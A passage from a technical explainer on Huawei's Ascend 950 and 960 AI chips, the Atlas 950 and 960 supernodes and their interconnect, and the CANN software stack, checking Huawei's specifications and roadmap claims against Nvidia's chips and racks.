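Epoch AI suggests another motive, a shortage of HBM. Chinese factories made very little HBM at the start of 2026 but plenty of LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows memory modules too far from the compute dies for ordinary HBM, and Epoch AI infers that HiBL is closer to LPDDR. If so, Huawei could start selling the 950PR early in the year and save its scarce HBM for the 950DT. The dates fit this account well, and it is compatible with Xu's because the cheaper memory was also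 easier for Huawei to get.

Whether the 950PR is faster than Nvidia's H20 depends on the workload. TrendForce cites a Chinese report that the 950PR has nearly three times the H20's computing power, which is about right in FP8. But the H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, at least two and a half times as fast as the 950PR, so the older Nvidia chip should be faster at decode when memory speed is the limit.

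### The specifications beside Nvidia's

The Ascend figures in the table come from Huawei's white paper and Xu's keynote, and the Nvidia figures come from Nvidia's published specifications. The table leaves out the higher speeds Nvidia advertises for matrices in which half the numbers are zero. A PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second.

| Chip | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth |
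|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, 28 cube cores | 0.80 | 1.56 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR, 32 cube cores | 0.92 | 1.78 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT, 36 cube cores | 1.03 | 2.01 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.98 | no FP4 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.98 | no FP4 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | about 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |

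Xu promised 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 in FP4 for the 950 series as a whole, and many reports repeat those numbers for both versions. Only the best 950DT reaches them, and a 950PR with 28 cube cores falls about a fifth short.

Even the exact figures are slightly high, because they add the vector cores' speed to the cube cores'. The white paper says cube cores are twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, yet the 32-core 950PR's total rises only from 486 to 919 trillion. These totals fit if the cube cores contribute about 433 trillion in FP16 and 866 trillion in FP8, and the vector cores add 53 trillion in either format. A plain matrix multiplication can use only the cube cores, so the FP8 figure overstates its maximum speed by about 6%. Huawei's product page for the Atlas 950 lists up to 1 EFLOPS for 1,024 950DTs, or 0.98 PFLOPS per chip. That is almost exactly the cube cores' share, though Huawei may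 have rounded.

The 950DT has about half the H100's arithmetic speed in FP8, but its memory is somewhat faster and almost twice as large. It has half the B300's memory bandwidth but less than a sixth of its FP4 speed. The 950DT's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth is unusually low. The 950PR has nearly the same ratio as the H100 and the B300, so it resembles an ordinary Nvidia chip that is weaker in both respects, while the 950DT's ratio is less than half of theirs. That is a sensible design for a company that can't match Nvidia's arithmetic speed and expects its chips to spend a lot of time on decode.

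The difference is even smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. DeepSeek's reported order for 160,000 chips would work out at $16,000 each. If that price is real, the 950DT would offer more memory bandwidth per dollar than the B300, not counting power and software costs.

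Huawei is ahead in the last column. Each 950 has 18 UnifiedBus ports, some of which also serve as ordinary server and Ethernet connections. The supernode depends on the capacity of these ports.

### What the timing tests revealed

Specifications give totals for a chip and say little about how its parts fit together. In October 2026, Shan and Patel published timing tests on a 950PR with 28 cube cores and 128 GiB of memory. (Huawei's monitoring tool showed it drawing 203 watts with no program running.)

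The testers mainly used a pointer chase, in which each memory location holds the address of the next one to read. A core can't start a read until it has finished the one before, so the test exposes the delay of each read, which a chip can normally hide by fetching several pieces of data at once.

Shan and Patel first ran increasing numbers of copies of a small chase at once. The time stayed near 134 nanoseconds for up to 18 copies, rose to 182 by 56 copies, and jumped to 391 at 64. A chip with 28 cube cores has 56 vector cores, so up to 56 copies can each have their own. Any further copy has to wait for a free core, which makes the run take about twice as long. The result is consistent with the stated number of working cores.

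Shan and Patel then ran the chase on each cube and vector core separately, through a 128 MiB chain, and recorded how long each core took at each address. Some addresses were quick for one core and slow for another. They compared these patterns for every pair of cores and found two groups, which matched the two dies. Any core can read any address, but the delay depends partly on which die the core is on. Kernel writers can ignore this and still get correct results, but those who want the best speed have a reason to keep data close to the cores that use it.

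In another test, one vector core ran a chase while a second core either read and wrote memory heavily or worked only on numbers it already held. If the heavy memory traffic slowed the chase more, the two cores had to share some path to memory. The results put the units into groups of three, such as units 0, 2 and 4. Shan and Patel also launched cube and vector work together to identify which two vector cores belong to each cube core. Their diagram shows which parts share resources, but not their actual positions on the silicon.

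All these tests measure delay, and Huawei's specification gives no delays to compare them with. Nor can they confirm the 0.80 PFLOPS or the memory bandwidth, which depend on how much work the chip completes when many operations overlap. A rough comparison is possible for the previous generation, the 910C. Lockwood cites a report that DeepSeek's researchers found it had about 60% of the H100's inference performance. Its specified FP16 speed is about 80% of the H100's, so some of its nominal power seems to have gone unused. Epoch AI expects the 950 to fall short of its specification too, mostly because Huawei's software is less mature.

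### How Huawei sorts dies and memory

No factory produces only perfect dies. If one of the 18 units on a die is faulty, the manufacturer can switch it off and sell the chip with fewer cores. Nvidia and other chipmakers do this too. Huawei had already sold the 910B in grades such as 910B2, 910B3 and 910B4.

Shan and Patel found that Huawei now sorts the memory stacks by quality as well as the dies, and tends to put weaker stacks with weaker dies. Top-grade memory would be partly wasted on a die with many dead cores, and poor memory would slow down a good die. Matching them by quality lets Huawei sell a few excellent chips and a larger number of modest ones, and discard fewer dies and memory stacks.

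The white paper's two grades of 950PR fit this pattern closely. The lower grade is exactly an eighth lower on four measures, with 28 cube cores instead of 32, 112 GB of memory instead of 128, 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth instead of 1.6, and 112 MB of cache instead of 128. Huawei used the lower grade for the Atlas 350, a plug-in card that went on sale on 20 March 2026. Neither grade uses all 36 cube cores, so Huawei can sell a fully working die at full strength only as a 950DT. The 950DT comes with 36, 32 or 28 cube cores and with 144 or 96 GB of memory.

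But the chip that Shan and Patel tested combines the lower grade's 28 cube cores with the higher grade's full memory. Huawei tends to pair weaker dies with weaker memory, but it evidently also makes combinations that the white paper doesn't list, perhaps when it has more good memory than good dies.

Buyers therefore can't determine a chip's exact specifications from the name "950PR" alone. Two machines with the same number of chips can differ by an eighth in speed, and a 950DT with 96 GB of memory has a third less than one with 144 GB. Kernel writers also need to allow for each grade, because software that divides a multiplication into 32 equal parts runs badly on 28 cores, where four parts have to wait for a second round.

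### The roadmap after September 2026

In his 2025 keynote, Xu planned one new generation a year, each with twice the computing power of the last. His fellow rotating chairman David Wang revised the plan at Huawei Connect on 17 September 2026. Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports that development of the 960 had gone faster than expected. It and AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets Nvidia* (2026) give the same new dates.

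| Chip | Plan of September 2025 | Plan of September 2026 | Planned speed, FP8 and FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | On sale since March 2026 | 1 and 2 PFLOPS |
| 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 950 supernodes already in commercial use | 1 and 2 PFLOPS |
| 960DT | Fourth quarter of 2027, as a single "960" | First quarter of 2027 | 2 and 4 PFLOPS |
| 960PR | Fourth quarter of 2027, as a single "960" | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 and at least 4 PFLOPS |
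| 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 2028 | 4 and 8 PFLOPS |
| 980 | Not in the plan | 2029 | Not announced |

The largest change is to the 960DT, the decode and training version, which is now due three quarters earlier than planned. It will also come before the prefill version, the reverse of the order Huawei planned for the 950. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the 960DT 288 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s, which would be more bandwidth than Nvidia's B300 has. Xu had promised only to double the 950's bandwidth, which would be 8 TB/s. However, 9.6 TB/s was probably Huawei's target all along, because Tom's Hardware lists 14.4 TB/s for the 970, and Xu said that chip would have at least 1.5 times the 960's bandwidth.

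The 960PR's speed is in some doubt. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that its FP4 performance will be double what was expected, which would mean about 8 PFLOPS. But Huawei gives its new supernode of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips an FP4 speed of 16 EFLOPS, or about 4 PFLOPS per chip. Huawei may reserve the higher speed for some versions or conditions. The industry analyst Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, cautions that several of the new numbers, including this one, still need a datasheet to confirm them.

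Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same manufacturing process as the 950, so Huawei would get the extra speed by putting more or larger dies in each package. Huawei would not have to wait for a new process, which makes it more believable that it could bring the chip forward by nine months. But each 960 would use more silicon and memory than a 950, and both are in short supply. Caijing reports that the 960DT will be "ready" in the first quarter, though a chip can be ready long before customers can buy it in quantity.

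The chips on Huawei's roadmap would not match Nvidia's current products in arithmetic speed. The Ascend 970, planned for 2028, would reach 8 PFLOPS in FP4, while Nvidia's B300 already reaches 13.5. The 970 would easily exceed the B300's memory bandwidth, but Nvidia will have newer chips by then.

### Designing chips with DeepSeek

The Information reported in October 2026 that engineers from Huawei and DeepSeek were designing future Huawei chips together. Neither company has published a specification that it credits to the other.

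A partnership of this kind would be useful to Huawei because model developers can see where a chip wastes time and make precise requests for changes. Long before the report, in its December 2024 technical paper on the V3 model, DeepSeek said it had set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on Nvidia's H800 just to move data between chips, and it asked chipmakers to give that job to separate hardware. The 950's communication engine does this job, though DeepSeek may not have inspired it, since Google's and Amazon's accelerators have similar engines.

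The chip has also influenced model design. Shan and colleagues describe DeepSeek's V4 as partly designed for inference on Ascend. V4 compresses the KV cache by a factor of about 50 for inputs of a million tokens, so a chip has to read much less data during decode. This helps Nvidia's chips too, but it matters more for a 950PR, with 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, than for a B300, with 8 TB/s.

Any jointly designed hardware probably won't arrive soon. Engineers usually settle a chip's main features at least two years before it ships, and the 960DT is due within months. If the collaboration is as recent as the report suggests, its results are more likely to appear in the 970 and 980.

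## How the Atlas 950 supernode links up to 8,192 chips

Huawei makes up for the limited speed of a single Ascend 950 chip by linking many of them in the Atlas 950. It announced the machine in September 2025 with up to 8,192 chips, but the versions it has since shown and put on sale have 1,024. Both sizes use the same cabinets, which hold 64 chips each.

### How developers split a model among chips

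Developers can divide a model among chips in several ways, and large systems combine them. In tensor parallelism, they split each table of parameters into one piece per chip. All the chips process the same tokens, each computes a partial result, and they must add these results together before any of them can continue. They do this in every layer, so tensor parallelism needs very fast links.

In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds several whole layers. It processes a group of tokens and passes the results to the chip that holds the next layers. Only these results cross the network, so traffic is light, but the chips that hold later layers sit idle until the first results reach them.

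Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model by putting different experts on different chips. A small part of the model, the router, picks the experts for each token only when the token reaches a layer that contains them, so where the tokens will go can't be known in advance. A large batch usually needs experts on most of the other chips, and all the chips send their tokens at the same time, so engineers call the exchange all-to-all. Among 1,024 chips there are more than a million pairs of sender and receiver. Each mixture-of-experts layer needs two exchanges, one to send tokens to their experts and one to return the results.

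In *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Huawei engineers calculated how much traffic each method causes when the company trains a mixture-of-experts model with two trillion parameters.

| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A piece of every table | Partial results to add up | 52.9% |
| Sequence parallelism | A piece of a long input | Results for the other pieces | 44.1% |
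| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens and the experts' results | 1.5% |
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a share of the training text | Corrections to the parameters | 1.3% |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Results at each handover | 0.1% |

The first two methods cause 97% of the traffic and usually involve only 8 to 64 chips, so Huawei put most of the bandwidth between chips that are close together. But the percentages depend heavily on the model. DeepSeek trained V3 without any tensor parallelism and spread its 256 experts per layer over 64 chips, so expert traffic must have been a far larger share of the total. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that models with very many experts need large-scale all-to-all exchanges.

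### One exchange at two link speeds

V3's published dimensions are enough to estimate how long such an exchange takes. The model represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers and sends it to eight experts. Suppose a chip has 4,096 tokens to process and all the experts they need are on other chips. In FP8, the chip sends 4,096 × 8 × 7,168 bytes, or about 235 megabytes. The results come back as 16-bit numbers and are twice as large, so the two exchanges together move about 705 megabytes.

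| Link speed in each direction | Time for both exchanges | Time for the experts' arithmetic at 1 PFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB/s | 0.7 milliseconds | 2.9 milliseconds |
| 100 GB/s | 7 milliseconds | 2.9 milliseconds |

An Ascend 950 can send at most 1 TB/s through all its ports together, while 100 GB/s is typical of the networks between ordinary AI servers. A program can exchange the data for one batch while the chip computes another, so at 1 TB/s the exchange adds almost no time. At 100 GB/s, the chip would be idle for more than half the time even if the program overlapped exchange and computation perfectly.

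During decode, delay matters more than bandwidth. One token's list takes 7 nanoseconds to send at 1 TB/s and 72 at 100 GB/s, both tiny compared with the 2.1-microsecond delay that Huawei gives between chips in the Atlas 950. V3 has 58 layers with experts and needs 116 exchanges per token, so these delays add up to about a quarter of a millisecond. On a network with a 10-microsecond delay, they would add up to 1.2 milliseconds, a serious loss for a service with a target of 7 milliseconds per token.

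### From one board to 160 cabinets

Epoch AI identifies the design in the *UB-Mesh* paper as the one behind Huawei's 8,192-chip supernode. Each board has eight accelerators, and each accelerator links directly to the other seven. Eight boards make up a cabinet, and each accelerator also links directly to the seven in the same position on the other boards. It can therefore reach 14 of the other 63 accelerators in the cabinet in one step. The remaining 49 are two steps away, since every accelerator can forward data.

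Sixteen cabinets stand in a grid of four rows and four columns, and each links directly to the other three in its row and the other three in its column. Together they form a group of 1,024 accelerators. Large switches then join eight such groups into a system of 8,192.

The Atlas 950 supernode shown in Shanghai in July 2026 consisted of 16 compute cabinets, each with 64 accelerators and 16 general-purpose processors, according to 陶 (2026) in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*. The blades that carry the chips plug directly into one another at right angles, so signals do not have to cross a large circuit board at the back of the cabinet.

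Electrical links connect the chips inside each cabinet, and optical links connect the cabinets. The paper had proposed using copper between neighbouring cabinets as well, because it is cheaper and fails less often. Xu said in his 2025 keynote that copper can join two cabinets at most. Optical cables reach much further but are less reliable, and he said Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable and extended their range to over 200 metres. If an optical path fails, the hardware is supposed to detect this and switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds. Tao adds that the communication cabinets contain optical switches, which can redirect light without first converting it into an electrical signal.

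The totals that Xu gave for the full system agree with the figures for a single chip.

| Full Atlas 950 | Huawei's figure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8,192 | 128 compute cabinets × 64 |
| All cabinets | 160 | 128 for computing + 32 for communication |
| Floor area | 1,000 m² | 6.25 m² per cabinet, including the space around it |
| FP8 speed | 8 EFLOPS | 8,192 × 1 PFLOPS = 8.2 EFLOPS |
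| FP4 speed | 16 EFLOPS | 8,192 × 2 PFLOPS = 16.4 EFLOPS |
| Memory | 1,152 TB | 8,192 × 144 GB, with 1,024 GB to the terabyte |
| Link bandwidth | 16.3 PB/s | 8,192 × 2 TB/s = 16.4 PB/s |

The memory figure assumes the larger version of the 950DT. With the 96 GB version, the machine would have 768 TB. The link bandwidth is the sum of what all the chips can send and receive at their own ports, but far less data can travel from one end of the machine to the other.

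Huawei lists 256 TB of "globally addressable memory" for the 1,024-chip version, but its accelerators can hold only 144 TB (1,024 × 144 GB, counting 1,024 GB to the terabyte). Part of the difference could be memory attached to the general-purpose processors. But 256 TB is exactly the range a 48-bit address can cover, so the figure may describe how much memory the system could address, not how much it contains.

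Xu also promised a training speed of 4.91 million tokens per second, 17 times that of the earlier 384-chip supernode. The full Atlas 950 has 21 times as many chips, so by Huawei's figures, a 950DT would train about 20% more slowly than the 910C it replaces. This fits the chip's lower speed in 16-bit arithmetic. For inference, Xu promised a 26.5-fold improvement, or about 24% more per chip, partly because the new chips support FP4.

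### UnifiedBus and the cost of distance

An ordinary AI server uses one kind of connection between the main processor and the accelerators, another among the accelerators, and a third to other servers. Each has its own protocol, so data must be converted when it passes from one to another. Huawei began developing UnifiedBus in 2019 to replace all three with one protocol and one type of controller, which it builds into its accelerators, processors and switches. The 384-chip supernode uses version 1.0, and the Atlas 950 uses version 2.0, whose specification Huawei published in September 2025.

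UnifiedBus lets an accelerator read or write another chip's memory by its address, much as it would its own. A program can therefore fetch part of a KV cache from a chip in another cabinet without that chip's software having to send it. The shared addresses also let operators pool processors and memory, so a job that needs more of either can draw on other parts of the machine.

The chips share one address system, but they reach memory on distant chips more slowly because Huawei accepts lower bandwidth over those links. Somala and Bye (2026) explain in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei would have to make "unfeasibly steep trade-offs" to give thousands of chips full bandwidth to one another at the same time.

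The *UB-Mesh* paper allows a rough estimate of how quickly the bandwidth falls. Its accelerator has 72 lanes, the individual channels that make up a link. At 112 gigabits per second, a common speed for such lanes, they carry 1 TB/s in each direction, which matches the figure for the Ascend 950. If the accelerator divides 56 of the lanes equally among its 14 direct neighbours, each neighbour gets four lanes, or about 56 GB/s. By default, the other 16 lanes lead out of the cabinet, so all the accelerator's traffic to other cabinets shares about 224 GB/s. Huawei may have divided the lanes of the Atlas 950 differently, and Epoch AI points out that the company hasn't published the bandwidth between pairs of chips or between the two halves of the machine.

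The network can move more than 56 GB/s between two neighbouring chips by sending part of the data through other chips, which Liao and colleagues call all-path routing. The sender adds eight bytes of directions to a packet, and each chip along the way uses them to forward it. This works well when the other links are lightly used, but in an all-to-all exchange every link is busy, so a detour for one pair of chips takes bandwidth from another.

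If the experts in the earlier exchange are spread evenly over 1,024 chips, only 6% of the possible destinations are in the sender's own cabinet. About 660 of the 705 megabytes then have to leave through the 224 GB/s connection, which takes about 3 milliseconds. That is slightly longer than the arithmetic takes, even without counting data that has to pass through a third cabinet on its way.

Software can reduce this traffic. When a token needs several experts in the same distant cabinet, the sender can transmit it once and have a chip there pass copies to the others. DeepSeek used a related method on Nvidia's chips when it restricted each V3 token to experts on at most four servers. Developers can also keep copies of heavily used experts in several cabinets. But they have to plan this for each model, and a plan that suits one machine may work poorly on another whose chips are linked differently.

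For training, Liao and colleagues propose a program that searches for the best way to divide the work. It places tensor and sequence parallelism on nearby chips first and leaves the longer links to pipeline and data parallelism. In their simulations, a cabinet with direct links trained models at 93% to 96% of the speed of one that connected every chip through large switches. The direct links also cut the network's share of the system's cost from 67% to 20%.

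These are good results for the simulated models, which had at most 32 experts, but DeepSeek's V3 has 256 in each layer. The simulations therefore support Huawei's design much better for older kinds of model than for the kind DeepSeek builds.

### Measurements from the 384-chip predecessor

Huawei has published more test results for its previous supernode, the Atlas 900 A3, which links up to 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks. Huawei Cloud rents it out as CloudMatrix384. Its total speed is about 300 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, each chip can send 400 GB/s to any other, even when all of them are sending at once. Huawei achieved this by using enough switches and optical modules to avoid bottlenecks, but the full Atlas 950 has more than 20 times as many chips to link.

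In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Huawei reported that an accelerator reading memory in another server lost less than 3% of the bandwidth it had within its own server, and that the extra delay was under one microsecond. Developers could therefore place experts almost anywhere in the machine. For decode with DeepSeek's R1 model, the engineers spread the experts over 160 chips, with only one on each die.

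In that arrangement, each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second, with less than 50 milliseconds between the tokens of a single answer. When the engineers tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds, each chip's output fell to 538 tokens per second because they had to use smaller batches. The engineers chose the test conditions, but the results are good evidence that a large Ascend supernode can run a demanding mixture-of-experts model efficiently.

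Huawei probably based its forecast for the Atlas 950 on the same test. Xu promised 19.6 million tokens per second for inference and called this a 26.5-fold improvement, which implies about 1,930 tokens per second for each chip in the older machine. If so, the forecast is based on a real measurement, but one taken on a network without the Atlas 950's bottlenecks between distant cabinets. The Atlas 950 might therefore have more trouble reaching its predicted speed on models with heavy expert traffic.

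### Against Nvidia's rack of 72 chips

Nvidia puts 72 GPUs in one rack and connects them through switches, so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. In the GB300 rack, which uses the B300 chip, this speed is 900 GB/s in each direction. It drops to about 100 GB/s per chip for traffic that leaves the rack, so developers try to keep tensor and expert parallelism inside it.

The table compares Nvidia's GB300 rack and its successor, Vera Rubin, with both sizes of the Atlas 950. The speeds for Vera Rubin come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster*, and the link speeds come from Epoch AI. The memory totals are the figures for single chips multiplied by the number of chips, assuming the 144 GB version of the 950DT.

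| | GB300 rack | Vera Rubin rack | Atlas 950, 1,024 chips | Atlas 950, 8,192 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 72 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Compute cabinets | 1 | 1 | 16 | 128 |
| FP8 (EFLOPS) | 0.32 | 1.2 | 1 | 8 |
| FP4 (EFLOPS) | 0.97 | 3.6 | 2 | 16 |
| HBM | 21 TB | 21 TB | 147 TB | 1,180 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.6 PB/s | 1.6 PB/s | 4.1 PB/s | 33 PB/s |
| Link speed per chip, each way | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1 TB/s | 1 TB/s |

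Xu said the full Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Vera Rubin rack, then called NVL144. That is correct for FP8, but in FP4 it would have only 4.4 times as much. He also said it would have 56.8 times as many processors, counting the two dies in each Rubin package as separate GPUs, as Nvidia did at the time. If each package counts as one processor, the Atlas 950 has 114 times as many.

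The 1,024-chip Atlas 950 fills 16 compute cabinets, but it is slightly slower than one Vera Rubin rack in FP8 and little more than half as fast in FP4. It is three times as fast as a GB300 rack in FP8. Its advantage is that it has seven times as much memory as either Nvidia rack and more than twice the memory bandwidth of the Vera Rubin rack. A service that stores many long KV caches could benefit from this.

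Huawei's chips also have high link bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed. A 950DT can send 1 TB/s for each PFLOPS of FP8, while a B300 can send about 0.2 TB/s. Huawei also has the advantage beyond the first 72 chips. By the estimate above, an Ascend chip has about 224 GB/s for traffic to other cabinets, more than twice what Nvidia provides outside the rack. The Ascend chip also needs less data because it computes more slowly.

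A customer who needs only 72 fast chips gains nothing from a network built for thousands. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that these systems make up for its weaker chips. The strongest argument for a large supernode is that it suits models with many experts. Spreading the experts over more chips lets each chip hold fewer of them and gives the model more total memory bandwidth. The messages sent between chips during decode are also small, so the bandwidth of each link matters less.

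### Power and failures

Xu's keynote gave no power consumption for the Atlas 950. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that the older 384-chip machine drew about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. The Huawei machine was about 1.7 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so it used more than twice as much energy per operation. If the Atlas 950 needed the same power per chip, the 1,024-chip version would draw about 1.5 megawatts and the full system about 12. The 950DT chip may need less power because it has less silicon than the 910C, but a full Atlas 950 is still a system for customers with their own large data centres.

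Having more parts also makes failures more frequent. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 Nvidia H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. 陶 presents this as a limit of clusters made from ordinary servers. Meta's paper on the model, however, attributes only about 8% of the interruptions to network switches and cables, and more than half to the GPUs and their memory, so a supernode would have most of the same problems.

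At the failure rate Meta experienced, a job on 8,192 chips would stop about every six hours, and a job on a single 72-chip rack would stop about once a month. It is fairer to compare systems of equal speed. Matching a 72-chip GB300 rack in FP8 takes about 324 Ascend 950DTs, so Huawei's system would have about four and a half times as many chip failures if both kinds of chip were equally reliable.

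Liao and colleagues estimated that a system of about 8,000 accelerators would have one network failure every 98.5 hours, compared with one every 13.8 hours if large switches and optical modules connected everything. Optical parts accounted for about 90% of the failures in the second design. The Atlas 950 uses optical links between all its cabinets, so the 98.5-hour figure may not apply to it unless Huawei's new optical parts are as reliable as Xu said.

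The paper also proposes a spare accelerator in every cabinet. If one of the 64 fails, the system activates the spare and redirects the links through a switch. Communication with the replacement takes an extra step, but the job can continue on 64 chips. Without the spare, software would have to rearrange the whole model for 63 chips, which is awkward because most ways of dividing a table assume a power of two.

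### What Huawei has delivered

Huawei reported that it had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip supernodes as of September 2025 and more than 750 as of July 2026, according to 李 (2026), in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”*. By September 2026 the total had passed 1,000. A thousand full-size supernodes would contain 384,000 chips, but the number would be lower if some customers bought smaller versions.

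Huawei first showed a real Atlas 950 in public on 17 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. It was the 1,024-chip version, and 李 reports a round-trip delay of 3 microseconds between its chips. Huawei also showed the Atlas 850E, a smaller, air-cooled supernode of up to 96 chips for customers whose data centres have no liquid cooling.

At its conference in September, Huawei said that Atlas 950 supernodes were in commercial use "at scale", but didn't say how many. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) mistakenly reported more than 1,000. In the keynote text that Caijing published, that number refers to supernodes with the older 910C chip.

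The 950 system that Huawei Cloud put on sale also has 1,024 chips. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives planned launch dates of 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere. The smaller 128-chip system that DeepSeek developed with Huawei would fill two cabinets.

Reports often mix up the two sizes of the Atlas 950. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* uses the 8,192-chip figures to describe the European launch. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) has the larger size in its headline, but the speed it gives, 2 EFLOPS in FP4, is for the 1,024-chip version. The machine it describes for an October conference in Jinan, which has 16 compute cabinets, is also the 1,024-chip version.

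Huawei had planned to sell the 8,192-chip system from the fourth quarter of 2026. That quarter still has a few weeks left, but there is no good evidence yet that a system of this size is working anywhere. A September report by the state news agency Xinhua, *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026), gives 1,024 chips as the maximum for the 950 generation. In the *UB-Mesh* design, 1,024 is also the largest group that can work without the big switches, and *UB-Mesh* predicts that many cloud customers will need only part of a larger system. Huawei may have found that the smaller machine is easier to build and sell.

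### The Atlas 960

Huawei has also shrunk its next supernode, the Atlas 960. The version Xu announced in 2025, planned for the fourth quarter of 2027, would have had up to 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets, an FP8 speed of 30 EFLOPS and 4,460 TB of memory. The version David Wang presented in September 2026 has 4,096 chips, about a quarter as many. It has about 1,000 TB of memory and an FP8 speed of 8 EFLOPS, the same as the full Atlas 950, which has twice as many chips.

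Huawei did not present this as a cut, and Xinhua described it as an increase from 1,024 chips to 4,096. The English press release, *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (newswit, 2026), calls the machine the Atlas 960E. The "E" might mean Huawei still plans a larger version under the original name, but the release doesn't mention one.

The main technical change is near-packaged optics, or NPO. In most large systems, electrical signals lose strength as they travel from the chip to optical modules at the edge of the equipment. Huawei's new component, Hi-ONE, converts the signals into light a few centimetres from the chip. Each Hi-ONE carries 7.2 terabits per second, and 5,500 of them replace 48,000 ordinary modules of 800 gigabits per second each. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 modules, but 48,000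 fits better because the two sets then have almost the same total capacity, at 39,600 terabits per second for Hi-ONE and 38,400 for the ordinary modules.

Huawei says the change saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per accelerator, which gives some idea of how much power a large supernode with ordinary optical modules uses for communication. Huawei also expects the time between faults to double and availability to reach 99.8%, which would still mean about 17 hours of downtime a year.

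Caijing also reports a Huawei simulation of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, in which chips used 2.75 times as much of their arithmetic capacity when grouped into supernodes of about 4,000 as when grouped into eight-chip servers. Huawei says that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters. But removing a 40% share entirely would make training only 1.67 times as fast. For faster communication alone to produce a 2.75-fold gain, communication would have to take up at least 64% of training time in the cluster of eight-chip servers. The comparison therefore seems to assume an unusually poor conventional cluster or to include other improvements.

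According to 华尔街见闻, the air-cooled version of the new supernode will go on sale in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled version in the fourth. The 960DT chip is due earlier, but customers who want it in a liquid-cooled 4,096-chip system will have to wait until about the date Huawei originally gave for the Atlas 960.

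## How programs reach the chip: CANN, TileLang and DeepSeek's libraries

Most AI programs start as PyTorch code, which specifies operations such as "multiply these two matrices" but not how a chip should carry them out. Several layers of software turn each operation into machine instructions. Nvidia has been building its version of those layers, CUDA, for nearly two decades. Huawei's version, CANN, is younger, and for years its users complained about it more than about Huawei's chips.

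### One multiplication on two platforms

Suppose a model multiplies a batch of data, X, by a table of parameters, W. The developer writes this in PyTorch as `X @ W`, and PyTorch checks which device holds the data. If it is an Nvidia chip, PyTorch calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library, which contains many kernels for this operation and picks one that suits the matrices' sizes and number format. The CUDA runtime puts the kernel in a queue with the addresses of its data, and the driver sends it to the chip.

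For an Ascend chip, the developer also installs torch_npu, Huawei's adapter for PyTorch, and places the data on a device called "npu" instead of "cuda". The line `X @ W` stays the same. The adapter passes the multiplication to CANN's operator library, which works out how to cut the matrices into tiles, chooses a kernel and queues it through CANN's runtime and driver.

| Layer | Nvidia | Ascend |
|---|---|---|
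| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with torch_npu |
| Matrix library | cuBLAS | CANN's operator library |
| Communication library | NCCL | HCCL |
| Language for kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |
| Compiler | NVCC | BiSheng |
| Runtime and driver | CUDA's | CANN's |

This works smoothly only if CANN already has a good kernel for the operation. If it has no kernel, the program either stops with an error or runs that step on the server's ordinary processor, which can make the whole model too slow to use.

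A compiled Nvidia kernel can't run on an Ascend chip because its instructions only work on Nvidia's chips. Recompiling the source code for Ascend doesn't work either, so developers have to redesign the kernel. A fast CUDA kernel organizes its threads in groups of 32, puts data in memory the threads share, and calls specific Nvidia matrix instructions. An Ascend chip multiplies matrices on separate cube cores, and a program has to explicitly move data into those cores' own buffers.

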